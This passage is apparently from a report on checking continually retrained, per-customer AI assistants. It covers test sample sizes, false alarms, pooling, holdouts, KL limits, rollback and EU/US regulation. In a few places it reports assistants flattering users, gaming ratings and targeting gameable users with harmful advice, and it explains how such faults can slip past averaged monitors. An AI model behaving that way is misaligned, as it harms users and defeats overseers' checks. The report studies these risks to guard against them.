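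One compromise is to average the model's weights from before and after training. Wang and colleagues tried this on their mathematics-trained SDPO model. An equal average raised its score on difficult science questions from 58.7 to 62.3, close to the original 62.9. Its logic score recovered less, from 74.5 to 76.4, compared with 81.6 before training. A variant that kept only the strongest directions of change raised the logic score to 79.4 but lowered the competition mathematics score from 56.4 to 50.2. Averaging can therefore undo part of the damage to shared weights, but it can also remove some of what the model had learned.

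## Checking a system that changes continually and differs for every customer

A vendor can restore last month's adapter for the furniture shop, but only after somebody notices that this month's is worse. A vendor that retrains an adapter weekly for each of 1,000 customers releases 52,000 models a year, and a good test result for one is weak evidence about the rest.

### How many responses a comparison needs

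Suppose 1% of an assistant's responses are bad, meaning that they give false information or break one of the firm's rules, and an update doubles this to 2%. To detect the change, an engineer compares a sample of responses from each version. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The second figure is the test's power. The number of responses needed from each version is about

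n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad responses, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. With rates of 1% and 2%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. How long that takes depends on the customer's traffic:

| Customer | Conversations a month | 2,300 from the new version alone | 2,300 from each version, side by side |
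|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 300 | Nearly 8 months | 15 months |
| Furniture shop | 6,000 | 12 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 small firms together | 300,000 | 6 hours | 11 hours |

The third column assumes that the log already contains enough responses from the old version. Even so, the small firm needs more than half a year to check the update, and weekly updates will have replaced the version more than 30 times before the test ends. The shop can't finish its test before the next update either.

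Small customers can still detect serious failures. With 300 responses from each version, the test has roughly the same power to detect a rise from 1% to 5%. The harm that a small firm can't detect is also limited, since a one-point rise adds only about 23 bad responses in 2,300, but across 1,000 such firms the total would be about 23,000.

The calculation also assumes that somebody recognizes every bad response. A judge model might catch only 80% of the bad responses and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. It would then flag 2.78% of the old version's responses and 3.56% of the new version's. Because the difference between the versions is smaller and most of the flags are mistakes, the engineer would need about 7,900 responses from each version.

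### False alarms

If the vendor tests 1,000 customers whose service hasn't changed, about 50 of them will show a significant difference by chance. About half of these will seem to have got worse and half better. Repeating the test every week would produce about 2,600 false alarms a year.

Real problems are hard to find among so many false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 customers are really getting worse service, and each customer has enough traffic to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The test will flag about 16 of them, along with about 49 of the other 980, so about three in four alarms will be false.

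The vendor could divide the 5% level by 1,000, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole round below 5%, but each comparison then needs about 7,100 responses per version. Retesting the flagged customers on fresh data usually takes fewer responses overall. Only two or three of the 49 false alarms would recur, compared with about 13 of the 16 real ones. However, a small firm would have to wait many more months for the second test.

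### What pooling gains and hides

Sixteen firms that each have 300 conversations a month have 4,800 in total, enough to compare two versions within a month if each firm sends half of its conversations to each version. Pooling conversations works well for finding faults that affect every firm, such as a bug in the training software or a poor new base model.

The pooled test works badly when an update harms only one firm in the pool. If the rate of bad responses rises from 1% to 10% at one firm and stays at 1% at the other 15, the pool's average rises only to about 1.6%. The pooled test would detect this about 40% of the time, while a test of the affected firm's own 300 conversations would detect it about 90% of the time, so the vendor should run both. Opposite changes can also cancel out in the average, as when an update makes the assistant better for eight firms and worse for the other eight.

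Grouping similar customers reduces this problem only if the vendor knows which similarities matter. Williams and colleagues' model learned to target users whose favourite colour was red. Few vendors would think to group customers by such a trait, and they would probably use industry and size.

When every firm has its own adapter, the pool also contains 16 different models. A good average shows that the vendor's training procedure usually works, but individual adapters could still be faulty.

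### Fixed tests before each release

A vendor can test every new version on a fixed set of questions without waiting for customer traffic. *Continual learning for AI agents and LLM systems*, a guide from Arize, which sells monitoring software, recommends running the old and new versions on the same cases with the same graders. The cases should include past failures, requests the assistant handled well, borderline requests, and unrelated "canary" cases that show whether the update damaged other behavior. For the furniture shop, a canary could be a request for another shopper's address.

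Such tests are cheap enough to run for every customer. A model that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of passing 300 relevant cases in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so passing them all is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing 1,000 adapters once a week would take 300,000 responses. Generating them would cost about $300 at 0.1 cents a request, the cost implied by Shopify's figures for its own small model. Grading them with a frontier model at 2.6 cents each would cost about $7,800.

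With fewer test cases, a bad version can pass by luck. A version that gives out addresses in 1% of relevant cases has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 such cases. If the vendor retrains and retests after each failure but the fault remains, the chance that one of the first three versions passes is about 75%.

Some companies generate the test cases automatically. ZenML's *Verifiable Continual Learning for AI Agents in Production* summarizes a talk by one of them, RELAI. RELAI's software takes a single logged failure and builds a simulation with artificial users, imitation tools and a definition of success. It then looks for a fix that works in the new simulation without breaking any of the earlier ones. In RELAI's own benchmark, which covered one scenario, a support agent's score rose from 78% to 97%, although the summary calls this a 10% improvement. ZenML points out that the method also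 depends on the software inferring the right simulation from one log. If a shop employee replaced a draft because of something a shopper had told her by phone, the software could build a test that requires the wrong answer.

A test suite can't reveal problems that none of its cases trigger. Shopify's benchmark didn't detect the problem with its workflow assistant, and public benchmarks didn't detect the harmful advice from Williams and colleagues' models. So the vendor should test each customer's assistant with its adapter and notes active, and try the same request with different user profiles. The vendor also has to update the expected answers, because the shop's old refund cases become misleading once the owner changes the rule.

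### Leaving some people on the old version

A holdout is a random share of conversations, people or firms that the vendor leaves on the old version. The holdout and the group on the new version experience the same outside events, such as a Christmas rush or new tax rules, so these can't explain a difference between them. Comparing the two groups in live use can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as it did with Shopify's workflows. This makes it the best-supported safeguard, provided the vendor measures the right outcome. For example, OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its A/B test because users liked it.

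Small holdouts take longer to detect a change. With 10% of conversations on the old version, detecting the rise from 1% to 2% takes about 9,500 conversations in total, compared with 4,600 for an even split. Collecting 9,500 conversations would take the furniture shop about seven weeks and the firm with 300 conversations a month more than two and a half years.

What the comparison can show also depends on what the vendor assigns at random. If each of the shop's employees sees drafts from both versions, the comparison shows which version writes better drafts, but not whether the new version is making employees stricter or more careless, because the same employees judge both. To find that out, the vendor has to keep some employees, or some whole firms, on the old version for months. Ten firms that each contribute 1,000 conversations then provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent conversations,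 because people at the same firm tend to behave alike.

People in a holdout also miss out on the update if it is an improvement. If the old version has the same fault as the new one, comparing them won't reveal it.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Some faults show up only later. A shopper who gave up on a refund may never reopen her case, but she may also stop buying from the shop. The shop could compare how many people from each group buy again within 90 days. Later outcomes can also reveal false claims of success, since a traveller who was wrongly told that a room was booked will find out at the hotel.

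With weekly updates, the vendor will have released about a dozen newer versions by the time a 90-day result arrives. The software must therefore record which version wrote each response, and the vendor must keep at least one version in service long enough to judge it. Later outcomes are also noisy, because people stop buying furniture for many reasons.

Late outcomes still can't reveal harm that the customer never discovers. For example, the assistant might talk someone out of a trip because the booking tool has failed. The vendor should also be careful about training on late outcomes or using them to choose between versions, because either can reward the model for changing the customer.

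### Keeping some signals out of training

The shop can track several signals, because a single trick is unlikely to improve all of them. Confusing replies may keep cases closed, but they should also lead to more phone calls. Cursor discovered Composer's needless questions this way.

One feedback signal can't be used to verify another if both have the same weakness. Flattery, for example, can raise ratings, thanks and return visits together. A better check is to have someone who doesn't use the assistant review a random sample of cases against the firm's rules. The vendor should keep the results out of the reward, because a model trained on them may learn to game the review too.

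More signals also mean more false alarms. When nothing has changed, ten independent signals, each tested at the 5% level, have a 40% chance of raising at least one alarm.

### Limiting updates and examining unusual gains

A vendor can limit how far each update moves the model, for example with a penalty on KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest that this reduces forgetting. But the divergence is an average over all requests, so a large change for a few people hardly affects it.

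Suppose the probability that an assistant encourages a harmful habit rises from 1% to 99% for 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. The KL divergence is about 4.5 for the affected users, but only 0.09 averaged over all users. Teaching the assistant to offer store credit in 31% of late-refund cases instead of 10% required a KL divergence of 0.17. A limit on average KL divergence high enough to allow even this partial adaptation would also allow the harmful change.

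If the vendor compares each weekly update only with the previous week's version, it can miss a fault that grows by one percentage point each time and reaches 52% of responses in a year. It should also compare each update with a fixed version that it has tested thoroughly.

One way to find targeting is to sort customers by how fast their reward has risen and read the conversations of those near the top. Targeting a few gameable users barely changes the overall average, but it can sharply raise those users' own ratings.

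The list will contain many innocent cases. Suppose the vendor has 100 drafts from before an update and 100 from after it for each of 1,000 customers, and the true keep rate is always 70%. The largest gain would still be about 21 percentage points, by chance alone. Other gains are large because personalization worked, as when the furniture shop finally gets offers of credit. The reviewer has to check how the assistant got the higher reward and judge whether the customer would approve. This safeguard is based on arithmetic and simulated users, and it can't find gaming that raises a reward slowly or by a small amount.

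### Rollback

Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. It shortens the time a fault remains in use but doesn't detect faults. Arize's guide recommends recording the versions of the model, test data and graders for each release, along with the scores, who approved it and a copy of what it replaced. It also suggests automating only changes that are narrow and easy to reverse, and requiring a person's approval for changes to permissions, spending limits and safety rules. The advice is sensible, but the guide gives no figures on how well it works.

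OpenAI needed a day to roll back GPT-4o. A vendor with a separate adapter for each customer can probably switch one customer back faster, but it also has to restore the base model, notes and tools that went with the old adapter.

Rolling back the model doesn't reverse a refund the assistant has already granted or undo the effects of advice somebody has followed. People may also keep habits they formed with the faulty version. Employees who stopped checking drafts because the assistant seemed reliable may not start again when the vendor restores a less reliable version.

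### Letting customers decide what the assistant learns

A customer often knows things that the log doesn't show. The shop's owner can see that the rule "always offer credit" is wrong because he allowed credit only during a sale. A vendor can show him each proposed rule, let him reject it, and let him choose which employees' corrections count. If the update is an adapter, which nobody can read, the vendor could instead show him how the old and new versions of the model answer 20 of the shop's recent cases.

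This control helps most with misunderstood preferences and outdated rules. It helps less with flattery, because a person who enjoys a flattering assistant may approve the change. A gameable user might approve much worse advice. An owner who receives 30 proposals a week will also probably tire of them and start accepting them unread. It would be better for the assistant to ask only about policy changes, such as who can get a refund, and to learn matters of style without asking.

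When the customer is a firm, the vendor also has to decide who can approve changes. At the payroll company, changes to identity checks should require the manager's approval, even if every employee would prefer to skip the checks.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. An assistant that drafts replies about refunds probably isn't high-risk. It could become high-risk if the payroll company used the assistant's records to decide which employees to promote.

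Article 15(4) is one of two provisions that deal directly with high-risk systems that keep learning. It concerns feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data that the system later learns from. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, if recruiters interview only the applicants that a hiring tool ranks highly, the log contains no results for the others, and retraining on it can reinforce the tool's original bias. Because the provision addresses biased outputs, it is less clear how it applies to an assistant that makes its customers easier to please.

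Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the act's requirements (European Commission, *Article 43*). Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this exemption covers only changes that stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. In one of the paper's examples, a personnel department regularly retrains a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether this is routine maintenance or a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider foresaw. Providers therefore have a reason to describe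 their planned changes broadly. For most of the listed uses, they also carry out the assessment without an outside body. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, though its conclusions are the author's own.

A provider could promise in such a plan that no customer's version will exceed a 2% rate of bad responses, but it will have replaced the version long before a firm with 300 conversations a month generates enough data to verify this. The provider would have to rely on test suites and pooled results instead, and should say so in the plan.

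An approved change to one system can also cause problems in another that relies on its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses the estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. A planned update makes the first system more accurate. The second then receives scores that differ from the ones it was validated on, and may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

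A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on legal duties, because it becomes the system's provider. New training data or revised instructions can count as a substantial modification if they affect compliance. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider to give the new one documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

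The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. It left Articles 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged but postponed the high-risk requirements, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 43 was not postponed, but there is nothing to assess under it until the requirements apply.

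Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. An exempt system may never have had an assessment in which its provider could determine changes in advance, so it is unclear how much the system can learn without losing the exemption. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

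The act may also apply to holdout experiments. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that companies often send randomly chosen users to a new version, and that it is unclear whether the exemption covers this. High-risk systems have a regulated procedure for real-world tests, but other systems seem to have none.

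A separate rule on manipulation, Article 5, already applies whatever a system's risk level. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, even if that effect wasn't their objective. It also prohibits exploiting certain vulnerabilities. But the text also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, and a court might have to decide whether that describes a model that learned to encourage gambling from ratings alone.

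### Predetermined change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, based on a 2022 law. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

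In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same on all devices or differ, for example between hospitals. A manufacturer could plan to retrain an alarm system on each hospital's patients and release the new version only if it misses no more emergencies than the old one. At a small hospital with few emergencies, that condition would be as hard to check as the rate of bad responses at a small firm.

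The main difference from the EU's listed uses is that the regulator reviews the plan before the changes happen, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to give itself unlimited permission. It also limits the system to improvements that somebody could describe in advance, which removes some of the appeal of learning from use. The furniture shop needs no such plan, because the FDA's rules apply only to medical devices.

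### Consent and deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act, even to low-risk assistants, and requires a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one possible basis, but people must be able to refuse it freely and withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Employees may not feel free to refuse their employer, so a firm that wants to train on their corrections will often need another basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on them.

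Who is responsible for using the data also depends on the purpose of the training. If the payroll company instructs the vendor to train an adapter for it, the company is normally responsible. If the vendor also uses the same conversations to improve a shared model for its own benefit, the vendor becomes responsible for that use and needs its own legal basis. The payroll company's agreement to the first use doesn't automatically cover the second.

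People can demand deletion of their data in several situations, including when they withdraw consent and no other legal basis remains. Deleting the log may not be enough. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and must be assessed case by case. It also said regulators can order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to do this in a 2021 settlement. The European Commission's list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes joint guidelines with the Board on how the AI Act and data-protection law interact.

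Deleting a shopper's data can conflict with the technical safeguards. The vendor may have made her complaint a permanent test case and used it to train an adapter that it keeps for rollback. If the vendor erases only the original conversation, the test suite still contains her words, and a rollback could bring back what the assistant learned from them. The vendor therefore needs a record of which test cases and adapters used each conversation. It can also build the test suite from invented complaints instead of real ones from the start, although an invented complaint may lack the detail that made the assistant fail.
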